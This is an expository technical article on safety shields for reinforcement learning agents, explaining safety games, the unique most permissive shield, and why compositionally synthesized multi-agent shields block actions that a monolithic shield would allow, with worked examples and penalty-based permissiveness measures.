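# Permissiveness lost when safety shields are synthesized compositionally

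## Shields, safety games and the most permissive shield

A shield is a filter between a learning agent and its environment. Engineers compute it in advance from a model of the environment and a safety rule, and at every step it blocks the actions that could lead to a violation of that rule. When several agents share an environment, the most direct approach is to treat them as one system and compute a single shield for it, called a monolithic shield (many papers write "centralized"). This often takes too much computation, so researchers assemble a composed shield from smaller ones, each covering one agent, one region or one property. The composed shield can be just as safe and still block harmless actions. Its permissiveness loss consists of the actions it blocks that the monolithic shield for the same model and rule allows.

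### Learning behind a filter

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … for some γ between 0 and 1. The agent finds out what an action does mainly by trying it, which is fine in a board game but can be dangerous on a road.

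In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether increasingly large penalties would prevent collisions between pairs of simulated agents crossing small grid maps. With independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns on its own, even a high penalty did not guarantee a collision-free evaluation, and the agents took more steps to reach their targets. On two of the four maps, they learned to give up on the target altogether.

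A shield filters an agent's actions for safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning and described two places to put the shield. In pre-shielding ("preemptive" in the paper), the shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. In post-shielding ("post-posed"), the agent can propose any action, and the shield passes it on to the environment if it is safe or replaces it with a safe one if it isn't.

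Post-shielding leaves open what the agent should learn about an action the shield rejects. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing the rejected action with a negative reward or assigning it the reward that the replacement action earned. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because punishment does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, and the second option gives the agent no reason to avoid them. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train on both the actual step and an invented one, in which the rejected action leads to the same next state with an extra reward of −10.

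The choice between the two forms is mostly practical. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), explains that pre-shielding is simple to add where the learning algorithm already accepts a list of forbidden actions, and that it leaves the final decision with the learner. Post-shielding is easier to attach to other algorithms, and it also works for a policy that has stopped learning. The difference hardly affects how much freedom an agent keeps, because each form converts into the other. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, by Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), turns a post-shield into a pre-shield by offering exactly the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged, and turns a pre-shield into a post-shield by adding a rule for replacing all other choices. So one can describe a shield solely by the set of actions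 it allows in each state.

### The safety game

A shield has to intervene while a crash can still be avoided, not just block the action that causes it. As Alshiekh and colleagues point out, a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge. Computing a shield therefore means solving a safety game to find the states from which a crash can no longer be avoided, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

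A safety rule requires that something bad never happens. More exactly, every violation shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that follows can repair it. Examples are "the tank never overflows" and "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". For the valve rule, the state has to record how long the valve has been open. Alshiekh and colleagues handle this by pairing each state of the model with the state of a small automaton that tracks the rule. The rule then becomes a set F of safe states.

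Two players then play on these states. The controller picks an action, and the environment picks any outcome of that action that is possible in the model. The controller wins if the play stays in F forever. The winning region W is the set of states from which the controller can win whatever the environment does.

A cart moves on a track of five cells. Cells 0 and 1 are level, cells 2 and 3 are an icy downhill slope, and cell 4 is a drop. The safety rule is never to enter cell 4. The controller has three commands, and the table shows where the cart may end up after each one. Where the table lists two cells, the environment picks one.

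| Cell | back | wait | forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The computation goes by elimination. It starts from the set of all cells, W₀ = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, and each round keeps a cell only if the cell is safe and offers at least one command whose outcomes all lie in the current set:

Wₖ₊₁ = { s in F : some action in s has all its possible outcomes in Wₖ }

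The first round removes cell 4, which is unsafe. The second removes cell 3, where every command may end in cell 4. The third removes cell 2, where every command may end in cell 3. The fourth removes nothing, because "wait" keeps the cart where it is in cells 0 and 1. So W = {0, 1}.

A shield that gives an absolute guarantee must treat cell 2 as losing, even though a cart there has broken no rule and could, with luck, get back to level ground. The environment can make the cart slide after every command.

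The set W is the greatest fixed point of the rule, meaning that applying the rule to W returns W and no larger set has that property. The empty set is also a fixed point, but a useless one. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the same descending iteration for more elaborate games, and it ends for the same reason, which is that the sets only shrink and there are finitely many states. The elimination never removes too much. If X is any set of safe states in which the controller can always remain, then each state of X has an action with all its outcomes in X, so X survives every round. One can also compute W by growing the set of dangerous states backward from the unsafe ones, as Koenighofer and colleagues do. This takes time linear in the size of the game graph.

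Alshiekh and colleagues allow an action exactly when all its possible outcomes lie in W. In cell 0, all three commands are allowed. In cell 1, "back" and "wait" are allowed, but the shield blocks "forward" because it might put the cart in cell 2, two steps before the earliest possible fall.

### Why there is one largest shield

A multi-strategy allows one or more actions in each situation, whereas an ordinary strategy picks exactly one. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) gives two reasons for using multi-strategies. If an action becomes temporarily unavailable, the controller can use another. Multi-strategies for different goals can also be combined into a narrower one that ideally meets all of them, which is the hope behind most composed shields.

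A shield is a multi-strategy that wins the safety game, and there are usually many of them. In the cart's winning region, three commands are safe in cell 0 and two in cell 1. A shield can allow any non-empty subset of these commands in each cell, which gives seven options in cell 0 and three in cell 1, so there are 21 safe shields. One of them allows only "wait" in both cells, so an agent behind it learns nothing.

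All 21 are contained in the one that allows every action in cell 0 and both "back" and "wait" in cell 1. For any finite model and safety rule, there is a unique most permissive shield. It is the union of all safe shields, meaning that it allows an action in a state whenever at least one safe shield does. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, state this as a known lemma from the theory of games.

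The lemma needs a proof because an agent restricted by the union of shields A and B can take an action that only A allows and, in the next state, one that only B allows. Neither shield alone would have permitted the resulting run. The proof shows that such runs are still safe.

If a safe shield allows an action in a winning state, every possible outcome of that action must lie in W. If some outcome lay outside W, the environment could pick it and then force a violation. The elimination removed that state because each of its actions had an outcome that was unsafe or already removed, so the environment could keep choosing such outcomes until the play reached an unsafe state, whatever actions the shield allowed. The shield would therefore not be safe.

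The union of all safe shields is itself a safe shield. Each action it allows comes from some safe shield, so each leads from W only into W. A run that begins in W therefore stays in W, even if the agent combines actions from different shields, and W contains only safe states. The union also allows at least one action in every state of W, since each of its members does. By construction, it contains every other safe shield. It is the only safe shield that does, because two such shields would contain each other and so be the same.

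The union is also the same as the rule read off from W above, which allows every action that stays in W. Every action in the union keeps the play in W, as just shown, and the rule is itself a safe shield, so the union includes it. Letting a shield use memory does not make it more permissive. In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) let strategies depend on the whole history of the play and still found that a safety game has a largest winning strategy, which depends only on the current state. For learning, a theorem in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) shows that the pre-shield and post-shield built from this strategy are both correct and interfere no more than necessary. Absolute safety guarantees that a most permissive strategy exists, but many other objectives do not guarantee one, including a rule that tolerates a small probability of failure.

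### The monolithic shield as zero point

With several agents, an action in the game is a joint action, made up of one simultaneous action per agent, and a state describes all the agents together. A monolithic shield that allows every joint action that stays in W is then the most permissive shield for the whole system. Any sound composed shield, however it is built, is one of the shields in the union. So if M(s) and C(s) are the sets of joint actions that the monolithic and composed shields allow in state s, C(s) is always contained in M(s).

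Because M is the unique largest shield, it is the natural baseline for measuring loss. The loss at a state s is the set of joint actions that are in M(s) but not in C(s). This set is empty exactly where composition loses no permissiveness, and no composed shield can be more permissive than M. The loss does not depend on the agents' goals, because neither shield uses the reward. Without a unique largest shield, there would be several maximal ones, none containing another, and the measured loss would depend on which one was chosen as the reference.

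A compositional shield can lose whole states as well as single actions. Suppose a composition method certifies only cell 0 of the cart's track. The resulting shield allows "back" and "wait" there but must block "forward", which could lead to an uncertified cell. It therefore loses "forward" in cell 0 and every action the monolithic shield allowed in cell 1.

Shields are synthesized compositionally despite these losses because the joint state space of a monolithic shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. One cart has five states, so ten carts on separate tracks have 5¹⁰ joint states, nearly ten million, with 59,049 joint actions in each. Realistic models become intractable with far fewer agents. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a monolithic shield for a platoon of three cars, two of them controlled by learning agents, and stopped the run after 12 hours, when it was less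 than 3% complete. A monolithic shield also restricts joint actions, so using it generally requires the agents to communicate at run time, which they cannot do in many applications.

Composed shields are most useful when the monolithic shield would take too much computation to synthesize. In those cases the exact loss of permissiveness usually cannot be computed either, so direct comparisons have to come from systems small enough for both shields to be synthesized.

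### Composition loss and model coarseness

A monolithic shield can also be needlessly strict, because it is the most permissive shield only for its model, and the model is usually rough. In their proof of minimal interference, Alshiekh and colleagues take any action their shield blocks and construct an environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, and in which the action carries a real risk of violation. The block is therefore necessary given the model, but the action may be safe in the agent's actual environment.

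Their example of a hot-water tank shows the size of the effect. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, the outflow is between 0 and 1, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Three seconds of full inflow with no outflow add 6 litres, so the shield blocks opening the valve at any level above 93. If the real pipe never delivers more than 1 litre per second, 3 litres of headroom are enough, and the shield is blocking safe openings at 94, 95 and 96 litres. This permissiveness is lost with a single valve and a single shield, without any composition.

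Treating the environment as an adversary also makes a shield stricter. In the survey by Koenighofer and colleagues, a drone flies past buildings in a wind that sometimes pushes it off course. The game considers only which gusts are possible, not how likely they are, so a cell beside a building counts as dangerous no matter how rare the gust that would cause a crash. Melcer and colleagues give an example with two agents. Their monolithic shield tracks only the agents' positions relative to each other, so the same shield works on four different maps, but it ignores walls. If two agents on opposite sides of a wall both move toward it, they can't collide, but the shield must still block that pair of moves because it would cause a collision on open ground.

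Let T(s) be the set of actions that are safe in the real environment. If the model covers everything the environment can do, then C(s) ⊆ M(s) ⊆ T(s). The gap between T and M comes from the coarse model and affects every shield built on that model. Permissiveness loss is the gap between M and C. A finer model narrows the first gap but may not narrow the second. It can even widen the second, because it may allow actions that the coarse model ruled out, and composition may then lose them. A small loss measured on a coarse model is therefore weak evidence that the loss would stay small on a finer one.

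The two gaps are harder to distinguish when the component shields use their own simplified models. Brorholt and colleagues compute each agent's shield from only the variables that agent observes, so each local model is coarser than the global one. Any strictness this causes is still due to composition, because the monolithic shield for the same global model doesn't have it.

A fair comparison therefore keeps the global model and the safety rule the same and changes only how the shield is built. A difference in the rule is easy to overlook. In the platoon, the original rule kept the gap between neighbouring cars above 0 and below 200 metres. Brorholt and colleagues had to lower the upper limit to 50 metres to get a monolithic shield at all, and they rightly timed the composed shield with the 50-metre limit too. If they had compared the 50-metre monolithic shield with composed shields for 200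 metres, the composed ones would have allowed gaps that the monolithic one forbids, and the measured loss of permissiveness could have been negative.

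## Why composing shields can remove safe actions

A shield built in steps can reproduce the monolithic shield exactly, with no loss of permissiveness, if every step uses the full state and joint actions. Losses begin when each component is more limited, for example when it uses fewer variables, covers only one agent's actions, or lacks information about what the other components block.

### Two rules, one after the other

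Suppose a system has two safety rules, with safe sets F₁ and F₂. An engineer can solve the safety game for F₁, delete the losing states and every action that the most permissive shield for F₁ blocks, and then solve the game for F₂ in the remaining model. The actions still allowed are exactly those that the monolithic shield for both rules allows.

Any shield that is safe for both rules is safe for F₁, so the most permissive shield for F₁ contains it, and the first step deletes none of its actions. It is therefore still available in the reduced model, where it is safe for F₂. Conversely, any shield that is safe for F₂ in the reduced model also enforces F₁, because the reduced model contains no way to break F₁. The two problems therefore have the same safe shields, so the unions of those shields are also the same. The order of the rules does not matter, but the first step has to use the most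 permissive shield, because the second step cannot restore actions that a smaller shield would remove.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) applies this approach to limits on a car's speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The algorithm solves the game for the speed limit first. It can then ignore the acceleration along any history that contains an illegal speed, because the first solution has already removed those histories. Each solution makes the next game smaller, and the final shield is still the most permissive one.

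One shortcut is to compute each shield separately on the original model and allow only the actions that both shields allow. Suppose a robot stands in a hall, where it can wait or enter a one-way corridor. At the end of the corridor, it must turn left or right into a room and stay there. Rule 1 forbids the left room, and rule 2 forbids the right room.

| Place | Shield for rule 1 | Shield for rule 2 | Intersection | Monolithic shield |
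|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | wait, enter | wait, enter | wait, enter | wait |
| Corridor | right | left | nothing | (losing state) |

The intersection allows the robot to enter the corridor but allows no action once it is there. The sequential method avoids this. Its first step deletes "left", so the only remaining way out of the corridor breaks rule 2. The second step therefore removes the corridor from the winning region and blocks "enter" in the hall.

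This error is the opposite of a permissiveness loss. Every shield that is safe for both rules lies inside each of the separate shields, so their intersection always contains the monolithic shield and can err only by allowing too many actions. If the intersection leaves at least one action in every state that is winning for both rules separately, it is itself a safe shield, so it cannot be larger than the monolithic shield and the two are equal. They can differ only when one of these states is a dead end, with no action left.

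Brorholt and colleagues exclude dead ends by defining the composition of two strategies only when they share an action in every state. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that guarantees this for paths through a graph. Whenever a finite path has a continuation that satisfies each rule separately, a single continuation must satisfy all of them. The path from the hall into the corridor does not meet this condition.

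The same difficulty arises with goals beyond safety, such as repeatedly returning to a certain state. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) combines separately computed sets of strategies only if the sets do not conflict. The method can therefore fail on a problem that has a solution, although conflicts were rare in the paper's tests. The algorithm in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) instead solves the games again on a smaller region until no conflict remains.

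For safety rules, solving one more game inside the intersection is enough to recover the lost permissiveness. In *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games*, Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2016) do this for digital circuits. They split a circuit's error condition into several smaller ones and solve a separate game for each, using only the variables that can influence that error. They prove that solving these smaller games never discards a winning move. They then solve a final game in which leaving the intersection counts as an error, and its solution is exactly the most permissive strategy for the undivided problem.

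The final game can still be large, so the benefit varies. Of 256 benchmarks that model a washing system with several tanks, Brenguier and colleagues solved 152 with this method and 132 with the standard algorithm. Of 108 benchmarks based on a bus arbiter, which decides what part of a chip may use a shared connection, the standard algorithm solved 106 and the best of their three compositional algorithms solved 93.

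The final game also assumes a single controller that sees the whole state and chooses the joint action, which agents that act on their own do not have.

### One forbidden combination

Adalat and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe. This is like two cars at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge, where 0 means waiting and 1 means driving on.

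| Shield | Agent 1 may choose | Agent 2 may choose | Allowed joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 0, or 1 if agent 2 chooses 0 | 0, or 1 if agent 1 chooses 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| Right of way for agent 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0) |
| Safe against any teammate | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The monolithic shield allows three joint actions, but the agents can use all three only if they coordinate when they choose. Without coordination, each agent needs its own fixed set of choices, and every combination of those choices has to be safe. Such a shield is rectangular, meaning that its allowed joint actions fill a rectangle in a table with agent 1's choices as rows and agent 2's as columns. The three safe joint actions form an L shape, and the largest rectangle inside it has two cells.

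There are two such rectangles, because agent 2 could have the right of way instead, which would allow (0, 0) and (0, 1). Neither rectangle contains the other. Their union is the L shape again, and the smallest rectangle around it includes (1, 1). The argument for a unique most permissive shield therefore fails for rectangular shields, because it requires the union of safe shields to be a safe shield of the same kind, and a union of rectangles is usually not a rectangle.

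A designer therefore has to pick one rectangle. Adalat and colleagues rank rectangles by the sum of the agents' numbers of choices and then by the product. Both rectangles here have a sum of 3 and a product of 2, so the tie is broken by a fixed ordering of the action sets, which is unrelated to safety or reward. The output of the splitting algorithm by Melcer and colleagues similarly depends on an arbitrary starting action and candidate order.

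Shields that tolerate a small probability of failure have a related problem even with a single agent. Heck and colleagues build such shields by adding one permitted choice at a time and checking after each addition that the shield remains safe. Choices that are acceptable separately can exceed the permitted risk together, so adding a less useful choice early can prevent a more useful one from being added later.

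The gap grows with the number of agents. If at most one of n agents may choose 1, the monolithic shield allows n + 1 joint actions, one where every agent chooses 0 and n where exactly one agent chooses 1. A rectangular shield allows at most 2, because if two agents were each free to choose 1, both could do so at once, so only one agent can have that choice and the others must choose 0. With ten agents, the best rectangle keeps 2 of 11 joint actions, and there are ten equally good rectangles, one for each agent that could be given the choice.

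With three or more agents, the shield that is safe against any teammate would rule out even 0 if each agent had to guarantee the whole rule, because two of an agent's teammates might both choose 1. Each agent can instead be held responsible only for violations it takes part in, much as Brorholt and colleagues divide a global rule into one property per agent. An agent may then always choose 0 but never 1, so the shield allows only the joint action in which everyone waits.

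Other rules fit rectangles even less well. Melcer and colleagues mention a rule that an even number of agents must pick a given action. If ten agents have two actions each, 512 of the 1,024 joint actions satisfy this rule, but a rectangular shield can allow only one of them. If the shield allowed any agent both actions, that agent could switch while the others kept theirs, and the even number would become odd. At the other extreme, when two cars are too far apart to meet in the next step, any action by one is safe with any action by the other. Their safe joint actions already form a rectangle, so the cars can choose independently without losing any of them.

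### Rectangles keep every winning state

If all agents see the full state, requiring rectangles can remove safe actions but never winning states. A safe state needs only one suitable joint action to survive a round of the elimination, and a single joint action is already a rectangle, with one choice per agent. Adalat and colleagues use a version of the elimination that looks for a safe rectangle in each state instead of a safe joint action. For the same rule and model, both versions remove the same states in every round and end with the same region W.

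Melcer and colleagues use the term "trivial solution" for a shield that prescribes one safe joint action in each situation. It exists whenever a monolithic shield does, but it leaves the agents nothing to learn. Better rectangular shields add choices to it. A designer can add them separately in each state, because every joint action the monolithic shield allows leads back into W.

Every safe joint action belongs to at least one rectangle, so some rectangular shield allows it. A safe policy that always picks one joint action in each state is itself a rectangular shield, so some rectangular shield also allows the best such policy. But someone has to choose the rectangle before learning starts, when nobody knows which actions will earn the most. In the example by Adalat and colleagues, the team's reward favours (1, 0). The shield keeps that action if agent 1 has the right of way and removes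 it if agent 2 does, although both versions allow the same number of joint actions.

### Safety against any teammate

An engineer who computes each agent's shield alone has to treat the other agents as part of the environment. Each action must then be safe whatever the other agents do, including actions that their own shields would block. This is stricter than requiring a rectangle, where an action only has to be safe alongside the actions that the other shields allow.

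In the two-agent example, this extra strictness removes one more joint action. Agent 1's shield blocks action 1 because agent 2 might choose it, and agent 2's shield blocks it because agent 1 might, although either block alone would keep the agents from both choosing 1.

Requiring shields to be robust, so that each agent's actions are safe whatever its teammates do, can also remove winning states, sometimes all of them. Under the even-number rule, no agent has an action that meets this requirement, because the others can always make the total odd. No robust shield therefore exists for ten agents, although the monolithic shield allows 512 joint actions.

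The car platoon of Brorholt and colleagues has the same problem in a more realistic setting. Each controlled car must keep a safe distance from the car ahead, but a car in the middle cannot stop the car behind from hitting it. A collision brings both cars to a standstill, and a stopped car cannot control the gap in front of it. No local shield therefore exists for a car in the middle, and Brorholt and colleagues note that letting it observe the gap behind would not help. The car would see the collision coming but could not prevent it.

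Adalat and colleagues found no robust shield for the rules they chose in three of their six test environments. One of these is a simulated warehouse in which an empty robot must not keep blocking a robot that is carrying a requested shelf. Whether the empty robot gets out of the way depends on both robots' moves in the same step. In some situations, none of its actions is safe against every move of the other robot, so it has no allowed actions. The two robots can still obey the rule if they choose compatible moves.

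### States that look the same

A component shield often observes only some of the variables. It cannot distinguish two states that differ only in the others, so it can allow an action in either state only if the action is safe in both.

In the cart's safety game, all three commands are safe in cell 0, but only "back" and "wait" are safe in cell 1. If the shield's sensor reports only "level ground" for both cells, the shield also has to block "forward" in cell 0, which is a permissiveness loss.

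Memory can recover some of this loss. The command "back" takes the cart to cell 0 from either cell, so a shield that remembers the last command can safely allow "forward" right after "back". Memory adds nothing for a shield that sees the full state, but here it makes up for part of what the sensor misses. Yang and Yoshida observe in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that most existing shields for such problems either assume a shared view of the global state or use local filters without memory.

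The safety rule itself also has to be translated into what an agent can observe. Let prj(s) be the part of state s that the agent sees. The ordinary projection of a safe set φ contains an observation as soon as one safe state produces it. Brorholt and colleagues show that a shield built on this projection can be unsafe, and they replace it with the restricted projection:

restricted(φ) = { o : every state s with prj(s) = o lies in φ }

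Under the restricted projection, an observation counts as safe only if every state that could produce it is safe. The paper's example again forbids one combination, this time of states instead of actions. Each of two agents has a bit and sees only its own, and the state (1, 1) is unsafe. The ordinary projection for agent 1 is {0, 1}, because bit 1 occurs in the safe state (1, 0). If both agents relied on the ordinary projection, both could switch from 0 to 1 in the same step and reach (1, 1). The restricted projection is {0}, because bit 1 also occurs in (1, 1). Using it restores safety, but neither agent may ever switch its bit to 1, even while the other stays at 0.

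If the rule depends only on variables that the agent sees, the two projections agree and translating the rule removes no safe actions. The agent's model can still be too coarse, because an unseen variable may affect how the visible ones change. The small games of Brenguier and colleagues leave variables out but are still lossless, because they keep every variable that can influence the error, directly or through other variables, and do not divide the control inputs.

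Missing information can also make a shield impossible. Suppose a lamp turns red or green at random before each step. When it is red, only (0, 0) is safe, and when it is green, only (1, 1) is. The monolithic shield allows exactly one joint action in each case, which is already a rectangle. But if only agent 1 sees the lamp, agent 2 has no action that is safe under both colours, so no shield can guarantee safety without communication. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) points out that earlier multi-agent shields required all agents to observe the same information, which they do not in most real tasks.

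### Losing track of the shield's state

When a safety rule depends on earlier actions, a monolithic shield can track them because it observes every joint action. An agent with its own shield observes its own actions but may not observe the other agents' actions, so it can lose track of the shield's current state.

Melcer and colleagues illustrate this with several agents that each control a valve. The agents observe the flow through every valve but not the valve settings, and an open valve sometimes carries no water for a while. When an agent sees no flow through another agent's valve, it cannot tell whether the valve is shut or open but dry.

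Suppose agent 2 controls such a valve, and agent 1 controls a pump that must not run while the valve is open. The pump is off. If agent 1 keeps it off for this step, agent 2 can safely open the valve or leave it shut, so the safe joint actions form a rectangle. In the next step, agent 1 may start the pump only if the valve is shut, but it cannot tell whether the valve is shut if no water flows. A composed shield can forbid agent 1 from running the pump whenever the valve might be open, which blocks the pump in many cases where the valve is shut. Or it can forbid agent 2 from opening the valve, so that agent 1 always knows the setting. Either way, the composed shield blocks something that the monolithic shield allows.

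Melcer and colleagues choose the second kind of restriction. Their method rejects an action if allowing it would leave the agents unable to determine the shield's next state from what they observe. They call a shield unambiguous if every agent can work out the next state by itself. This holds, for example, when each observation belongs to only one shield state. They prove that if the monolithic shield is both rectangular and unambiguous, their method returns a maximally permissive shield, which in that case means no permissiveness is lost.

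Adalat and colleagues require only that an agent can work out its own allowed actions from what it has observed, so it need not know the complete shield state. If agent 1 controlled a fan that is safe to run with the valve open or shut, it would not need to know the valve's position, and agent 2 could keep both options.

### Promises stronger than the rule

Many composed shields start from a separate rule for each agent, chosen so that together the rules imply the global rule. These rules can be stricter than necessary, in which case the composed shield blocks every joint action that breaks an agent's rule without breaking the global one.

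For example, two machines might share a 4-kilowatt supply, with each able to draw 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 kilowatts. Their total draw must not exceed 4 kilowatts, and 15 of the 25 joint actions satisfy this rule. If the machines must choose independently, the most permissive safe shield lets each draw up to 2 kilowatts and allows 9 joint actions. Limiting each machine to 1 kilowatt is also safe but allows only 4. Of the 11 safe joint actions lost under this tighter limit, 6 are lost because the machines choose independently and 5 because the limit is stricter than necessary.

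A promise can also be too strong because it lasts too long. On the single-lane bridge, agent 2 could promise always to choose 0. This keeps (1, 0) available to agent 1, but agent 2 never crosses. A rectangular shield that tracks turns could alternate the right of way between the agents. It would let both agents cross and would allow two joint actions at every step, as the permanent promise does.

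Designers sometimes use promises that are too strong because nothing weaker works without coordination. In Pressure Plate, another environment used by Adalat and colleagues, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The global rule is that until someone reaches the goal, a runner who is in or beyond a doorway must always have an open way back. No robust shield for this rule exists from the starting position, because a holder could step off its plate at any time. For their ordinary shielded agents, Adalat and colleagues therefore used a stronger rule that forbids the runner to enter or pass either doorway. This rule is safe whatever the holders do, but it also rules out every crossing that would be safe with both holders in place.

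Brorholt and colleagues call finding good local properties "an art" and leave it to the engineer. A well-chosen promise can restore actions as well as remove them. For example, if the holders in Pressure Plate promise to stay on their plates until someone reaches the goal, and the runner's shield may rely on that promise, the runner can go through the doors.

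## Penalties for blocked actions

Inclusion ranks two shields only if one allows everything the other allows, which is not true of the two right-of-way shields for the single-lane bridge. Even when inclusion does rank two shields, it does not measure how much less the smaller one allows. One solution is to assign a penalty each time a multi-strategy blocks an action, so that a lower score means more permissiveness.

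### Goals without a largest strategy

Many goals other than safety have no most permissive strategy. Suppose a robot at a dock can stay or leave at each step, and it must eventually leave. A multi-strategy that lets it stay for up to n steps and then blocks "stay" works for every n. The union of all these multi-strategies fails because it would let the robot stay forever. Any multi-strategy that works must block "stay" at some point, and one that blocks it a step later would also work and allow more.

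Bernet and colleagues prove that a game with a largest winning strategy is essentially a safety game. Suppose an infinite path stays in the winning region but loses. For every finite prefix of this path, some winning strategy follows the prefix and then wins from where it ends. A largest winning strategy would contain all of these strategies, so it would allow every finite prefix and therefore the whole losing path. A largest winning strategy can thus exist only if every infinite path that stays in the winning region wins, as in a safety game.

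Bernet and colleagues instead look for a strategy that allows all the behaviour of every memoryless winning strategy. Such a strategy always exists and needs only finite memory. They find it by adding a counter that limits how often the play can visit unfavourable states, then solving a safety game in which the counter must not overflow. At the dock, a memoryless strategy that allows "stay" once allows it forever, so the only winning one is to leave immediately, and the strategy they look for does not have to allow anything else.

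### The mean penalty

*Measuring Permissivity in Finite Games* (Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues, 2009) introduced penalties for blocked moves. It proves that in games where the controller must reach a target, a most permissive strategy under these penalties exists, needs no memory, and can be found in polynomial time.

The 2011 paper by Bouyer and colleagues extends the idea to goals such as visiting a state infinitely often. Each move of the controller has a weight of at least 0. After a history h that ends in one of the controller's states, a multi-strategy σ pays for everything it blocks there:

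charge(h) = sum of the weights of the moves that σ blocks after h

Nothing is due where the environment moves. The mean penalty of an infinite play is the long-run average of the charges along it:

mean penalty of a play = lim sup (n → ∞) of (total charge over the first n positions) / n

The definition uses the upper limit because the average may not converge. A play that violates the objective has an infinite penalty. The mean penalty of σ is the supremum of the penalties of all plays that σ allows. The environment's positions also count toward n, so if moves strictly alternate, a penalty of 1 at every controller position gives a mean penalty of 1/2. The shield scores below instead count each joint action as one step.

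How the penalties are combined makes a large difference. Suppose blocking "stay" at the dock carries a penalty of 1, and we compare leaving immediately with staying for up to n steps. A discounted sum multiplies a penalty incurred after n steps by λⁿ, for some λ between 0 and 1.

| Way of combining charges | Leave immediately | Stay for up to n steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted sum | 1 | λⁿ |
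| Mean penalty | 0 | 0 |

The total penalty is the same because the worst play encounters exactly one blocked action in either case. A strategy without memory can therefore be optimal, but the total does not reflect the extra freedom to stay for a hundred steps. The discounted sum does reflect it, but waiting longer always lowers the sum further, so there is no best multi-strategy. The mean penalty is unaffected by the block, since a single penalty vanishes in an infinite average.

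Bouyer and colleagues prove that an optimal multi-strategy for the mean penalty always exists, although it may need infinite memory. One of their examples, which could describe a robot on patrol, has a self-loop with a penalty of 2 for blocking it. The robot can linger in a corridor or go to a charger, which it must visit infinitely often, and from the charger it returns to the corridor. If the multi-strategy lets the robot linger for k steps before blocking the self-loop to force each trip, the worst play repeats a cycle of k + 2 steps with one penalty of 2, so the mean penalty is 2/(k + 2). Raising k after every trip brings the mean penalty down to 0. With finite memory, k has an upper limit, so the mean penalty stays above 0. The mean penalty can therefore be 0 even if an action is blocked infinitely often, as long as the blocks become rare enough.

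### Choosing sets instead of moves

Bouyer and colleagues compute the lowest mean penalty by translating the problem into a mean-payoff game, in which players use ordinary strategies to compete over a long-run average reward. In each of its states, the controller picks a non-empty set of moves to allow. Its reward is −2 times the total weight of the moves it leaves out, and the opponent then picks any move from the set. The factor of 2 is there because each original step now takes two steps. The best average reward the controller can guarantee equals the negative of the lowest mean penalty.

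A state with ten moves has 1,023 non-empty sets of moves, so this game can be exponentially larger than the original. A second translation avoids this growth by asking the controller about one move at a time. Whenever the controller allows a move, the opponent decides whether to mark it, and at the end the play follows the last marked move. This game has polynomial size, so deciding whether some multi-strategy has a mean penalty of at most x is in both NP and coNP. This means that "yes" and "no" answers both have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time.

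The algorithm uses a different shortcut, which relies on the fact that the opponent can rank the moves in each state from worst to best for the controller and always pick the worst one allowed. If the controller allows a certain move, it loses nothing by also allowing every better one, and it avoids the penalties for blocking them. In a state with ten moves, the algorithm therefore has to compare only ten sets. For unit weights and a safety rule, it runs in time polynomial in the size of the game graph.

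The ranking depends on what happens later in the game, including future penalties. The algorithm may therefore block a safe move because it leads to a part of the game where the controller has to block more moves.

### Systems with probabilities

*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) applies penalties to games that also involve chance. The requirement is now a bound on a probability or on an expected total, such as "reach the goal in at most five moves on average". A multi-strategy is sound if every strategy that picks only allowed actions meets the bound, whatever the environment does.

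There are two ways to combine the weights of blocked actions into a penalty. The static penalty adds the weight of every blocked action once, over all states of the model. The dynamic penalty is the expected sum of the weights incurred during a run, for the worst combination of allowed choices and environment behaviour. If a multi-strategy blocks an action in a rarely visited state, that action counts fully in the static penalty but hardly at all in the dynamic one. The dynamic penalty suits tasks that end, because it is infinite for a shield that must block something at every step forever.

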